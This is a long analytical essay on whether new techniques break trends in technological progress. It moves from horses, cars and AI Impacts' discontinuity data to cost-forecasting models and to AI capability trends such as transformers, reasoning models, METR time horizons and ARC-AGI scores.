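Steam engines affected some horses well before 1820. Watt defined horsepower to compare his engines with mill horses, and he told the brewer Whitbread that one engine could do the work of 200 of them. *The Triumph of the Automobile and Its Incipient Decline* mentions a Watt engine that powered a London brewery for decades. Jones is right about the total number of horses, however, which kept growing long after that. Railways even created work for horses, which carried goods and passengers to and from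 the stations.

The figure of a 90% fall between 1930 and 1950 seems wrong. According to federal statistics, the number of horses and mules on American farms fell by about 60% in that period, from about 19 million to nearly 8 million. The number away from farms did fall by about 90%, but between 1905 and 1930. The total peaked at more than 25 million in the 1910s and did not fall by nearly 90% until about 1960.

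With these corrections, horses disappeared over more than 40 years, one job at a time. Steam engines replaced them in mills, electric trams on street railways, cars and lorries on the roads, and tractors in the fields. Each replacement could still be quick. Buggies went from half of new road vehicles to almost none in ten years. Jones's main point therefore still holds, because steady improvement in engines can produce a fast change in any one job once engines become good enough for it. But a forecaster can't date that change from the trend in engines without also knowing how good engines must be to do the job.

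### What an observer in 1880 could have predicted

Imagine someone in 1880 who wants to know when machines will replace horses on the road and collects all the relevant figures.

The quality of carriages would not have helped anyone predict when the car would be invented, overtake the horse or come into mass use. Other figures from the trade would have been misleading, since the carriage industry was prospering and employed more than 90,000 people in 1890. Animal feed's share of American energy peaked in the 1880s. This part of the history best supports Ruthenis.

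Extrapolating travel speed would have worked little better. The trend for long journeys was based on trains, so extending it would have given faster trains. Speeds on ordinary roads had been almost flat for decades before the automobile arrived, and nothing in the record showed that this was about to change, so extending that trend would have given a horse's pace in 1901. This counts against the view that forecasters can ignore techniques and simply extend the trend in performance.

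The observer would have learned most from the weight of engines. A carriage needs roughly a horse's power from an engine it can carry, and engine makers could have said how far they were from that. Benz and Daimler separately produced their first cars within months of each other, which suggests that the date depended more on the state of engines than on one person's inspiration. An observer who followed engine weights, and knew that internal combustion was worth following, might have guessed that somebody would build a practical car before 1900, but could hardly have guessed 1886. Benz's petrol engine had been running since the previous New Year's Eve, but very few people knew of it.

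The same figures, if recorded beyond 1886, would have been a good guide to when cars would overtake horses. By 1893 Benz was selling a car with 3 horsepower, and by 1900 his company's engines gave up to 16. Anyone who extended this trend could have seen that cars would soon be much faster than horses. But nobody could have made this forecast in 1880, because the trend began with the first cars.

Someone trying to predict the mass use of automobiles could have inferred from the demand for city transport that people would pay for an alternative to the horse. New York still had 120,000 horses in 1908. But they could not have inferred which alternative people would use, and electric trams met much of the demand first.

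Once cars were on sale, a forecaster could have estimated the date of mass use much more accurately. The number of cars grew from 8,000 in 1900 to nearly 80,000 in 1905, compared with about 3.3 million horses and mules. If cars had kept multiplying at that rate and the number of horses and mules had stayed the same, the two would have been equal in 1913. Nakicenovic estimates that cars actually caught up in 1917. The same method applied in 1900, using the growth from 90 cars in 1897, would have predicted 1904. The error therefore fell from 13 years in 1900, when cars were a luxury for the rich, to four years in 1905, when they made up about 2% of road vehicles.

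The forecaster of 1905 would still not have known how many cars people would eventually want. In the late 1920s, many analysts thought the American market was nearly saturated. Nakicenovic explains that they had seen cars finish replacing horses. The number of cars kept growing, though more slowly, from 23 million in 1930 to 125 million in 1983.

### One case among many

People choose the car as an analogy because everyone knows it replaced the horse almost completely. Few people draw lessons from the steam car, which was also a new technique with a different lineage from the horse and also looked promising in 1900. Because people chose the car's history for its dramatic outcome, it cannot show how often new techniques replace old ones so completely.

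It also cannot show how long the next replacement will take. The other replacements Nakicenovic covers varied widely in speed. Steamers made up 1% of the American merchant fleet's tonnage in 1819 and passed 90% only in the 1920s. Manufacturers tried automatic gearboxes in 1904, but these did not reach half of new American cars until 1953. Disc brakes were on a few cars in the early 1900s and on half of new American cars in 1970, after engineers had perfected the design for aircraft. Brakes on all four wheels went from just over 1% of new cars in 1923 to 90% in 1927. A forecaster who took the car's 30 years as typical would have predicted the steamship's takeover about 70 years too early and that of four-wheel brakes about 26 years too late.

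## How often new technologies have broken the trend

To learn whether new techniques usually break trends, we need many cases besides the automobile, including unremarkable ones. AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI might develop, has collected examples of sudden progress. Other researchers have tested how well simple extrapolation would have predicted the cost of dozens of technologies.

### Measuring a jump in years

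AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have predicted, and measures its size by how many years early the progress came.

Suppose a metric stands at 100 and has been rising by 2 a year. Two years later, when the trend would have put it at 104, someone introduces a device that scores 154. The device is 50 points above the trend, which is 25 years of progress at the old rate, so the discontinuity is 25 years. This result depends heavily on the old rate. If the metric had been rising by 10 a year, a device 50 points above the trend would have been a discontinuity of only five years.

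AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how the researchers chose the old rate. They judged by eye whether the earlier points looked more like a straight line or an exponential, and switched to a new, faster trend only after two surprising points in a row. They called a jump "large" if it was worth at least 100 years of progress at the old rate. Almost any new point can look surprising in a noisy or sparse record, so a researcher also judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend. Those that did were called "robust".

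### The ten events

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) describes an investigation of 37 trends, though AI Impacts' main page gives the number as 38. Of the 38, 20 had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress, and 12 (32%) had at least one that was both large and robust. Ten events produced all the large, robust jumps. AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014, since updated) reports 53 other events that produced smaller or less certain jumps.

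| Event | Metric | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| The Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
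| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

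Nuclear weapons, an example Thane Ruthenis uses, are the clearest case of a new technique breaking the trend. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to roughly twice. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They used nuclear fission, which physicists had only recently discovered, and nobody would have reached it by improving chemical explosives.

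Grace gives two other possible reasons the jump was so large. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. A nuclear chain reaction also needs a minimum mass of material, so engineers could not begin with a weak version and improve it gradually. There may have been no jump in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts found no clear sign that early nuclear weapons did better than ordinary explosives on that measure, though it considers the evidence weak.

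The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It used steam engines and sails, which ships already had, and as far as Grace can tell, it was built because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it was a good idea. A boiler exploded on the maiden voyage, and the owners never filled the holds. After years of losses they sold the ship, which then laid the second telegraph cable. Nobody built a larger ship for about forty years, so the *Great Eastern* was a poor guide to where shipping was going.

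The *Great Eastern*'s jump also shows how much the choice of curve matters. AI Impacts had no complete record of the world's largest ships, so it used Royal Navy ships instead. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in their size. But their growth was closer to a hyperbola, a curve that speeds up until it reaches infinity at a fixed date, in this case the late 1860s, and the ship was 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

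Arthur's test is whether a technology uses a principle new to its purpose. Four of the ten events pass easily: the first cable, the first flight, the bomb and the missile. The second cable replaced the first, which had worked for only about a month. The superconductor was a new kind of material showing a known effect. The pyramid, the ship, the gun and the bridge owed their records mainly to size, although the bridge also relied on a new theory of design. So a large jump is not good evidence that somebody has found a new technique.

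### Why some new techniques arrive far ahead

People usually adopt a new technique once it is slightly better than the old one, but transatlantic flight shows that a large jump can still happen. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But early aeroplanes could fly only a few hundred feet. By the time they had the range to cross the ocean, in 1919, years of gradual improvement had made them about four times as fast as liners, and all of that improvement appeared in the transatlantic speed record at once.

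The missile had to produce a jump for a similar reason. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so it must start very fast to go far. To cross the Atlantic it needs about 7,000 knots, and the fastest aircraft in AI Impacts' record for that crossing flew at 288. The chart of transatlantic speeds gave no sign of the jump, but Grace points out that someone following rocket speeds could have predicted it, because rockets were improving faster than aircraft and the speed they needed was known.

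### How common such jumps are

AI Impacts calls the 32% a loose upper bound on the share of all trends that contain a large, robust jump, because its researchers were looking for jumps. They asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. This gave them around ninety suggestions, and they investigated some of those for which they could find data. A trend that nobody found remarkable had little chance of being included. The group also studied some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

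Several of the 12 trends are also near-copies of each other. Three involve the pyramid, because the group recorded the tallest structure in three slightly different ways, and two involve the *Great Eastern*. Counting by subject instead doesn't lower the share, since nine of the 21 subjects had a large, robust jump. Three of those nine concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

A forecaster mainly needs to know how likely a trend is to jump before the forecast date. On average, the trends had about one large, robust jump per thousand years, which would give a 1% chance in any decade. That is probably too low for a modern trend, because some of the records go back to antiquity and nine of the ten events happened after 1800. But selecting trends for jumps biases the estimate upward, and it isn't clear which bias is larger.

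The kind of metric seems to matter. The 16 trends that measured a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, counting uncertain ones, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. AI Impacts also had six trends that came closer to measuring what a product is for, and none had a large jump. Six is a small number, but the result makes sense if many people work directly on a product's main purpose and so leave few big gains for one person to find. The 20 trends that had kept to one shape were also about half as likely to contain jumps as the ten that had looked linear at some times and exponential at others, all of which contained them.

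The investigation covers only progress that came earlier than the trend predicted. If a metric stood still for a century and then caught up with its old trend in one leap, AI Impacts would not count the leap as a discontinuity, even though every forecast based on that trend would have been wrong for that century. Some stalls last much longer. After the great Egyptian pyramids, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

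### Sempere's fifty technologies

In *Added techprior database* (2020), the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to get a less biased sample by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had not been thinking about discontinuities. He read about each one and decided whether its history plausibly contained a jump. He thought that 19 did, 13 might and 18 probably didn't. He rated the jump "big" for 12 of the 50 (24%), including aviation, aluminium, radar and nuclear weapons.

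Sempere did not calculate the jumps in years, because he wanted to include technologies that have no good figures. As a result, his verdicts mix performance with use. He counts the automobile because of how quickly Ford could produce cars, and petroleum because it took off in about 1850. One critic replied that the use of a technology will surge whenever it replaces something worse, so a surge is weak evidence that performance jumped. The transistor is also a doubtful case. Sempere attributes its jump to the MOSFET, the kind of transistor that made modern chips possible, but another critic pointed out that the price of computation fell at practically the same rate before and after the MOSFET's invention in 1959.

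To compare his result with AI Impacts' 32%, Sempere guessed that a thorough investigation would confirm a third of his 12 as large and robust, which gives four in 50, or 8%. A member of AI Impacts thought even this might be too high, because the list mixes broad subjects such as robotics with narrow ones such as condoms, and a broad subject contains so many technologies that at least one is likely to have had a big discontinuity. To check this, Sempere split his list into broad and narrow subjects and found a big discontinuity in 24% of each group.

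Both projects covered eight of the same subjects. Sempere rated seven of them as plausibly big discontinuities, and AI Impacts found three large, robust jumps. If the same proportion of his 12 plausible cases held up, about five of the 50 technologies would be big discontinuities, which is close to his guess. With so few shared cases, the agreement could easily be luck, but about one technology in ten is more believable than one in three.

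Sempere's list is less encouraging about predicting when a discontinuity will happen. For each technology with a big discontinuity, except printing, he measured the years from the technology's beginnings, or from 1750 if it was older, to the discontinuity. The average was 88 years, and the range was 13 to 163.

### A jump, a steeper slope or neither

Neither project counted how often a change of technique led to a jump, and Grace lists this among her open questions. The individual cases had no typical outcome.

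The telegraph, the aeroplane, the bomb and the missile produced jumps, while printing mainly sped up growth. Book production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it, but the earlier figures are too rough to show a clear jump. The land speed record had recently been rising by 1.8 miles an hour each year, and this increased to 164 around the time jet-propelled cars arrived.

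Other new techniques had no visible effect on the trend. Telecommunications companies replaced copper cables with optical fibre under the Atlantic from about 1980, and total capacity kept growing smoothly. Penicillin produced no break in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling fast, partly because of an earlier drug. The airspeed record, which Scott Alexander uses as an example, jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress only once, in 1956, so the change from propellers to jets in the 1940s didn't cause such a jump, even though Arthur counts the turbojet as radically novel. These cases support the claim that a trend can continue through a change of technique, but they don't show that it usually will.

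Jumps and steeper slopes often occurred together. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. At most six of the other 23 trends had any jump. She suggests that people who see a jump should expect more fast progress, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

Part of the link may come from how AI Impacts measures jumps. The highest known temperature at which any material superconducts (conducts electricity with no resistance) rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the discoveries of the 1980s and by 5.7 degrees a year after them. At the new rate, three years of progress add 17 degrees, which would have taken about 42 years at the old rate. If researchers announced that gain all at once, it would count as a 39-year jump, even though only the rate of progress had changed.

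A forecaster can correct for a single jump worth 25 years, because every later milestone arrives 25 years early, but after a change of slope the old forecast gets worse every year.

### Predicting costs from past costs

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested extrapolation but did not look for breaks in the trend. They used all 62 technologies, from beer to transistors, for which they could find at least ten consecutive years of figures on cost and production. For each one, they fitted a formula to the data up to a past year and compared its forecasts with what happened next, a method called hindcasting.

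They compared several formulas, including a general form of Moore's law, in which the cost of a unit falls by the same percentage every year, and Wright's law, in which it falls by the same percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was close behind, because production tended to grow exponentially, and when it does, the two laws predict nearly the same costs. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that when one of the laws gives a large error, the other usually gives a similar error in the same direction.

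Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be. They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They describe cost as a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y_t is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, the drift μ is the average yearly change in y_t, and n_t is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks don't fade in this model. If a shortage raises the cost of solar panels by 20% this year, the model's central forecast is for the cost to stay 20% above its old path, whereas a forecaster who fits a fixed line expects the cost to return to that line.

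Suppose a forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and then predicts the cost τ years ahead. The error in y has a variance of

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from the shocks that accumulate between now and the forecast date. The second comes from error in the forecaster's estimate of the drift, which has a larger effect the further ahead they project it. The second term is larger than the first once the forecast extends further ahead than the record goes back.

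Farmer and Lafond checked this with 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large. The reason seems to be that shocks tend to come in runs, so that a year of unusually fast progress is often followed by another. To allow for this they added a parameter θ, which they set at 0.63 to match the observed errors. The variance becomes

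K²A/(1 + θ²), where A = −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)

With this correction, the formula matched the errors well at nearly all horizons. Some of the 53 trends had changed slope, and the errors include those failures. Progress more than 11 years ahead tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though this finding rests on fewer data.

### A forecast for solar panels

Farmer and Lafond applied the formula to solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. From 33 yearly changes, they estimated a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. For 2030, τ is 17, and the central forecast is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or $0.15. τ + τ²/m is 25.8, so A is 66.2. This gives a variance of 1.07 and a standard deviation of 1.03.

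A band of two standard deviations on each side should contain the true price about 95% of the time. Because y is a logarithm, the forecaster divides the central price by e^(2.07), which is 7.9, to get the bottom of the band and multiplies by the same number to get the top. The table gives the band for 2030 and two earlier years.

| Year | Central forecast per watt | 95% band |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.19 to $1.28 |
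| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.29 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.18 |

The band is wide, but it leaves only about a 5% chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

Dividing the standard deviation of 1.03 by the drift of 0.10 a year gives an error of about ten years. So someone who predicted in 2013 that panels would reach $0.15 in 2030 should not have been surprised if they got there ten years early or late. A trend gives a more useful date when progress is fast compared with its yearly ups and downs. The cost of transistors, for example, fell by about 39% a year, with a K of 0.24, and the same calculation over 17 years gives an error of about three years.

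### Technologies missing from the records

These results are good evidence for extrapolating the cost of a technology that already exists. They are much weaker evidence about what happens when one technique replaces another, because most of the records follow a single product, such as polystyrene or the black-and-white television. Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if its unit kept the same function throughout, which makes a record less likely to span two techniques. DNA sequencing is an exception, because its record spans the change to a new kind of machine in about 2008. It improved the fastest and had the largest yearly shocks of the 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond kept.

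The 13 excluded technologies include nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. People who expected cheap nuclear power in the 1950s could not have known to exclude it. The records also measure cost per unit, while AI forecasts are mostly about what the best system can do. AI Impacts' records of speeds and heights are closer to measuring the best performance, but they have the selection problem.

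No collection of costs or records can include a technology that nobody has managed to build. Fusion power has been a goal since the 1950s and still has no price per kilowatt-hour. Sempere's list does include perpetual motion machines, with the comment that none of them work, but only because of Wikipedia's headings. The data therefore can't show how long people usually wait for a technique they want, or how often they never get it.

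Even successful inventions enter such a database late. Nagy and colleagues required ten years of figures, so if usable figures for American cars began in 1900, cars would have qualified in about 1910, when Americans already had almost half a million.

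## What new techniques have done to trends in AI

The leading technique for processing language with machines has changed three times since 2014. Neural networks replaced hand-designed translation systems, the transformer replaced recurrent networks after 2017, and in 2024 developers began training LLMs to reason at length before answering. Researchers measured performance before and after each change, so we can check whether the trend jumped, steepened or continued as before. But all three techniques succeeded, so we can't learn from them what happens to a trend when nobody finds a successor.

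### Neural machine translation

Before 2014, the best translation programs worked from tables of phrases. Developers compiled the tables from human translations, then designed separate components to choose and order the phrases. A neural system is a single network trained on sentences paired with their translations, and improving the tables would not have led to it.

Researchers usually test translation programs by comparing their output with human translations and scoring it out of 100. For English to French in 2014, a standard phrase-based system scored 33.3, and the best entry in that year's competition scored 37.0. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le at Google reported 34.8 with a neural network. Within a year, a version that handled rare words better reached 37.5. In 2016 Google reported 41.2 and began moving its public translation service to neural networks.

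The first networks were worse than the best older system and later ones only narrowly beat it, so the record didn't jump when the technique changed. The trend probably steepened afterwards, because phrase-based systems had been improving slowly, whereas the networks gained about four points in two years.

A forecaster could not have predicted this from the translation scores of 2013. They would have learned more from the neighbouring fields of speech and image recognition, where neural networks had recently overtaken older methods. That would have supported a guess that translation would follow within a few years, much as someone could have anticipated the intercontinental missile from the speeds of rockets but not from those of aircraft.

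### Scaling laws before the transformer

The LSTM (long short-term memory) was the standard recurrent network before the transformer. In the discussion of *A Bear Case*, one reader claimed that nobody had found smooth scaling laws for language before the transformer, so its arrival must have been a break in the trend. Another reader pointed to a paper from the Chinese company Baidu.

In that paper, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks on larger and larger samples of data and recorded how the error fell. For language, they used between 0.1% and 40% of a collection of about a billion words. The error followed a power law:

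error = α × m^β

Here m is the amount of training data, and α and β are constants. For networks that predicted the next word, β was about −0.066. At that rate, cutting the error by 10% takes five times as much text, and halving it takes nearly 40,000 times as much. The curve was steeper for translation with LSTMs and attention, where β was −0.128.

Two sizes of LSTM and a recurrent network with a different design all had almost exactly the same β, which sets the steepness of the curve. Hestness and colleagues concluded that a better design lowers the whole curve but doesn't make it steeper, and reported that they had not yet found anything that makes it steeper. They thought developers could plan on gains from more data and computing power, whereas advances in design "often depend on unreliable epiphany".

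So researchers already had a trend to extend in 2017, and those who measured it distinguished it from the discovery of new designs. They published half a year after the transformer appeared but didn't test one. Although they were looking for a steeper curve, they had not singled out the design that would soon replace the networks they were measuring.

### How much of the gain came from the transformer

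In Epoch AI's series on how well the best language models predict text, Thomas Kwa saw practically no jump when the transformer arrived. The rate of improvement rose to less than twice that of the best LSTMs up to 2016, and some of that rise might come from a change of test partway through the series.

A smooth line could mean that the transformer was one modest improvement among many. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms had cut the computing power needed to train a model to the same level by a factor of 22,000. They then undid the improvements in a small modern transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing power it needed.

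Most of the improvements saved less than half the computing power, and their savings overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings, including the change from LSTM to transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold gain in efficiency, but together they produced only a 7.9-fold gain, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

Their proposed explanation is that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's error fell faster as computing power increased. At a high level of error, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as the transformer. At a lower level it needed 29 times as much, and the trend implies about 77 times at the largest budgets of 2017. The table shows the result of extending the trend to the budgets of 2023. Because the savings multiply, each share is a share of the logarithm of the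 total saving.

| Change | Saving at 2023 budgets | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Smaller changes | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | 3,360-fold | 100% |

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on, and worked out a better balance between the two.

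If these figures are right, the invention of the transformer in 2017 produced years of apparently steady progress. The computing power used for notable models was growing about fourfold a year, and each increase widened the transformer's lead over the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of otherwise identical transformers, each larger than the last, becomes 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs. The same series shows no progress in algorithms when compared with an ordinary transformer.

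Kwa attributed smooth trends to the averaging of many small improvements. A single large discovery can also leave the trend smooth if developers need years to build machines big enough to benefit from it. But such a trend would stop if computing power stopped growing, and a forecaster who thought the trend came from a steady supply of new ideas wouldn't expect that.

The result also suggests that the transformer improved the exponent in Toby Ord's formula for the compute needed to reach a given accuracy, although in the formula better algorithms do not change the exponent. A future technique might improve it too.

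However, the extrapolation is long, since the largest transformers in the experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the leading models of 2023. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the multipliers are sensitive to the LSTM's exponent, and that more careful tuning might have made LSTMs look better. They did not run experiments on training data, and their total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. They disagree with Hestness and colleagues about whether a new design can change the exponent, but that team had compared only recurrent networks for language and had varied the amount of data instead of computing power.

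A technique whose advantage grows with scale, such as the transformer, may look unremarkable in a small experiment, or even worse than the old technique, until somebody spends a great deal of money on it. This matters for dating a discovery, and it gives some support to Steven Byrnes's suggestion that someone may already have published the next technique without attracting much attention.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

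Kwa's best example of accumulation is the nanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small LLM to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. By early 2025, competitors had cut the training time 15-fold through 21 changes, which affected almost every part of the model and its code. Each change sped up training by about 14% on average.

The speedrun measures something different from what Gundlach and colleagues measured, though the two results look like opposites. Competitors in the speedrun can save time by any means, including code that makes better use of the chips and arithmetic with fewer digits, whereas Gundlach and colleagues counted only calculations. The contest also begins with a transformer and keeps the model small, so it shows how far people can improve a technique once they have it but would not reveal an advantage that appears only in large models.

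Both kinds of progress probably contributed to the trend after 2017.

### How reasoning models work

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. Earlier LLMs could already write out intermediate steps if a user asked them to, but their developers hadn't trained them specifically to do it well. The new training works roughly like this:

1. Developers give an LLM a problem with a known answer, usually in mathematics or programming.
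2. The model writes many attempts, each with its own chain of steps.
3. A program checks which attempts reached the right answer.
4. Training adjusts the model's weights so that it becomes more likely to produce chains like the successful ones.

After many rounds, the model tends to try alternatives and correct its mistakes. Developers can then improve its answers by letting it write for longer.

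This technique developed directly from the LLM, so it's a poor analogue of the car replacing the horse. But it added a new way of turning computing power into performance. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change improved performance about as much as using ten times the computing power in the first stage of training, though each answer costs more. John Crox found that effective computing power grew 10.7-fold a year, so a single jump of that size would have put AI about one year ahead of its old trend.

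Nobody could have predicted from a chart of past progress when this technique would appear either. A forecaster in 2023 who knew that models gave better answers when they wrote out their steps might have guessed that some company would train models to write better steps. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model about four months after o1-preview, which suggests that several groups were close to developing the technique.

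### Time horizons before and after

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR had software engineers attempt 228 tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier, and then had models attempt the same ones. In the version that Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, use as their baseline, the chance p of completing a task that takes a person t minutes is

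log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

where a depends on the model and b is the same for all models. When p is a half, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes.

METR first estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. Later estimates are closer to four months, which Newsroom America also gives in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So growth became 1.7 to 2.4 times as fast.

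Suppose a forecaster in March 2023 had started with GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes and assumed that horizons would double every seven months. The table compares that forecast with METR's figures.

| Model | Released | Forecast for that month | METR's figure | Forecast reaches that figure in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 35 minutes | 60 minutes | August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1 hour | 3.6 hours | August 2026 |
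| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 1.8 hours | about 12 hours | September 2027 |

The forecast is six months late for the first model, a year late for the second and 19 months late for the third. A single jump would have made the forecast late by the same amount each time, so the growing error suggests that the trend became steeper. METR later lowered some of its figures for recent models by up to 20% in a correction, but this makes little difference to the dates.

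Nobody made this forecast in 2023, because METR did not publish the measure until 2025. Epoch AI's index, which combines scores from many tests, shows a similar pattern. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch reports that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year instead of roughly 8. Extending the slower rate from GPT-4 would have predicted GPT-5's score for about April 2026, eight months after GPT-5 achieved it.

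Epoch dates the change to April 2024, five months before the release of o1-preview, so reasoning models may not be the whole cause. The best models in the two months after that date were ordinary LLMs. But Epoch got this date by fitting two straight lines to a small number of models, so it could easily be off by several months.

Measuring progress in minutes is also a problem. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of METR's tasks was for AI systems. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were only slightly harder than tasks that take 2 minutes, but outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with task length. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Several of the best models of 2023 and 2024 had horizons between 2 and 30 minutes.

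This makes those models' horizons unreliable, but it probably doesn't explain the acceleration. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into human time, the points almost exactly matched METR's trend. The flat range mainly affects how to interpret a particular horizon, such as 10 minutes.

The transformer and reasoning models each roughly doubled the rate of progress at most, well short of the eightfold acceleration that Kwa estimates Thane Ruthenis's scenario requires. Two cases can't rule out a larger change, but neither is a precedent for one.

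### Puzzles designed to resist scaling

The change looks far more abrupt on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Chollet intended the puzzles to test how well a system handles unfamiliar problems, so that memorising more material would help very little.

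At first this worked as he intended. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024, although developers had enormously increased computing power in between. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored about 76%. LLMs had been gaining little more than one point a year, so by AI Impacts' measure of discontinuities, this was a jump of more than 50 years of progress at the earlier rate.

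But that trend includes only general-purpose LLMs. Programs built specially for the puzzles improved from 33% to about 55% during 2024, on a similar set of hidden puzzles. o3 was perhaps a year ahead when compared with the best score by any method. OpenAI had also trained it on some of the public practice puzzles. A trend in the best performance has to include every technique, as an envelope curve does, or a new one will seem to arrive more suddenly than it did.

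Scores can also jump without an obvious change of technique. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, introduced ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them. According to the foundation, the best model scored 0.5% at launch. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63% in September on the version of the test that treats all developers alike. Someone extending the trend from earlier in the year would have expected almost no progress.

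Kwa challenged people who think LLMs generalise poorly to build a test that models will not master until someone makes a crucial discovery. He said people keep trying this, and models keep mastering the tests within a year or so. Another reader answered that test designers prefer tasks that a program can mark, which are also the easiest tasks to train a model on. Models may therefore master one test after another while improving more slowly at work that is hard to mark.

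### A forecast that growth would flatten

In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argued that AI progress might be about to level off. It fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The midpoint of the best fit was 6 June 2025, so growth on this curve was already slowing.

The fit depends on the measure of error. This one minimises the squared error in minutes, whereas METR fits a line to the logarithm of the horizon. Missing a 200-minute horizon by 10% gives a squared error of 400, while missing a 4-minute horizon by half gives only 4. The curve therefore follows the last few models closely, and the earlier ones, which had the clearest exponential growth, have little effect on it.

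They also proposed a model with two S-curves, one for the basic LLM and one for reasoning:

horizon = g₁ × base × (1 + g₂ × reasoning)

Here g₁ and g₂ are constants, and the reasoning term is zero for models without that training. The best fit put the midpoint in November 2024 for base models and in June 2026 for reasoning. In this model, new techniques multiply the effect of old ones instead of replacing them. The paper proves that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows quickly until the last one passes its midpoint, and then levels off. So a trend can look exponential for years even though the gains from every technique behind it eventually run out.

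Ge and colleagues wanted to show that the data couldn't exclude a plateau. They said they weren't offering a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was also plausible. In their view, METR's forecast amounts to predicting that breakthroughs will keep coming, and they left others to judge whether another as large as reasoning was likely.

The simple S-curve failed almost immediately. It passed near GPT-5's 3.6 hours two months after its midpoint, so it could never have risen much above 7 hours, but METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as the paper, at about 12. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander lists the curve first among trends whose end people announced too early, and charts it with the next model that came out.

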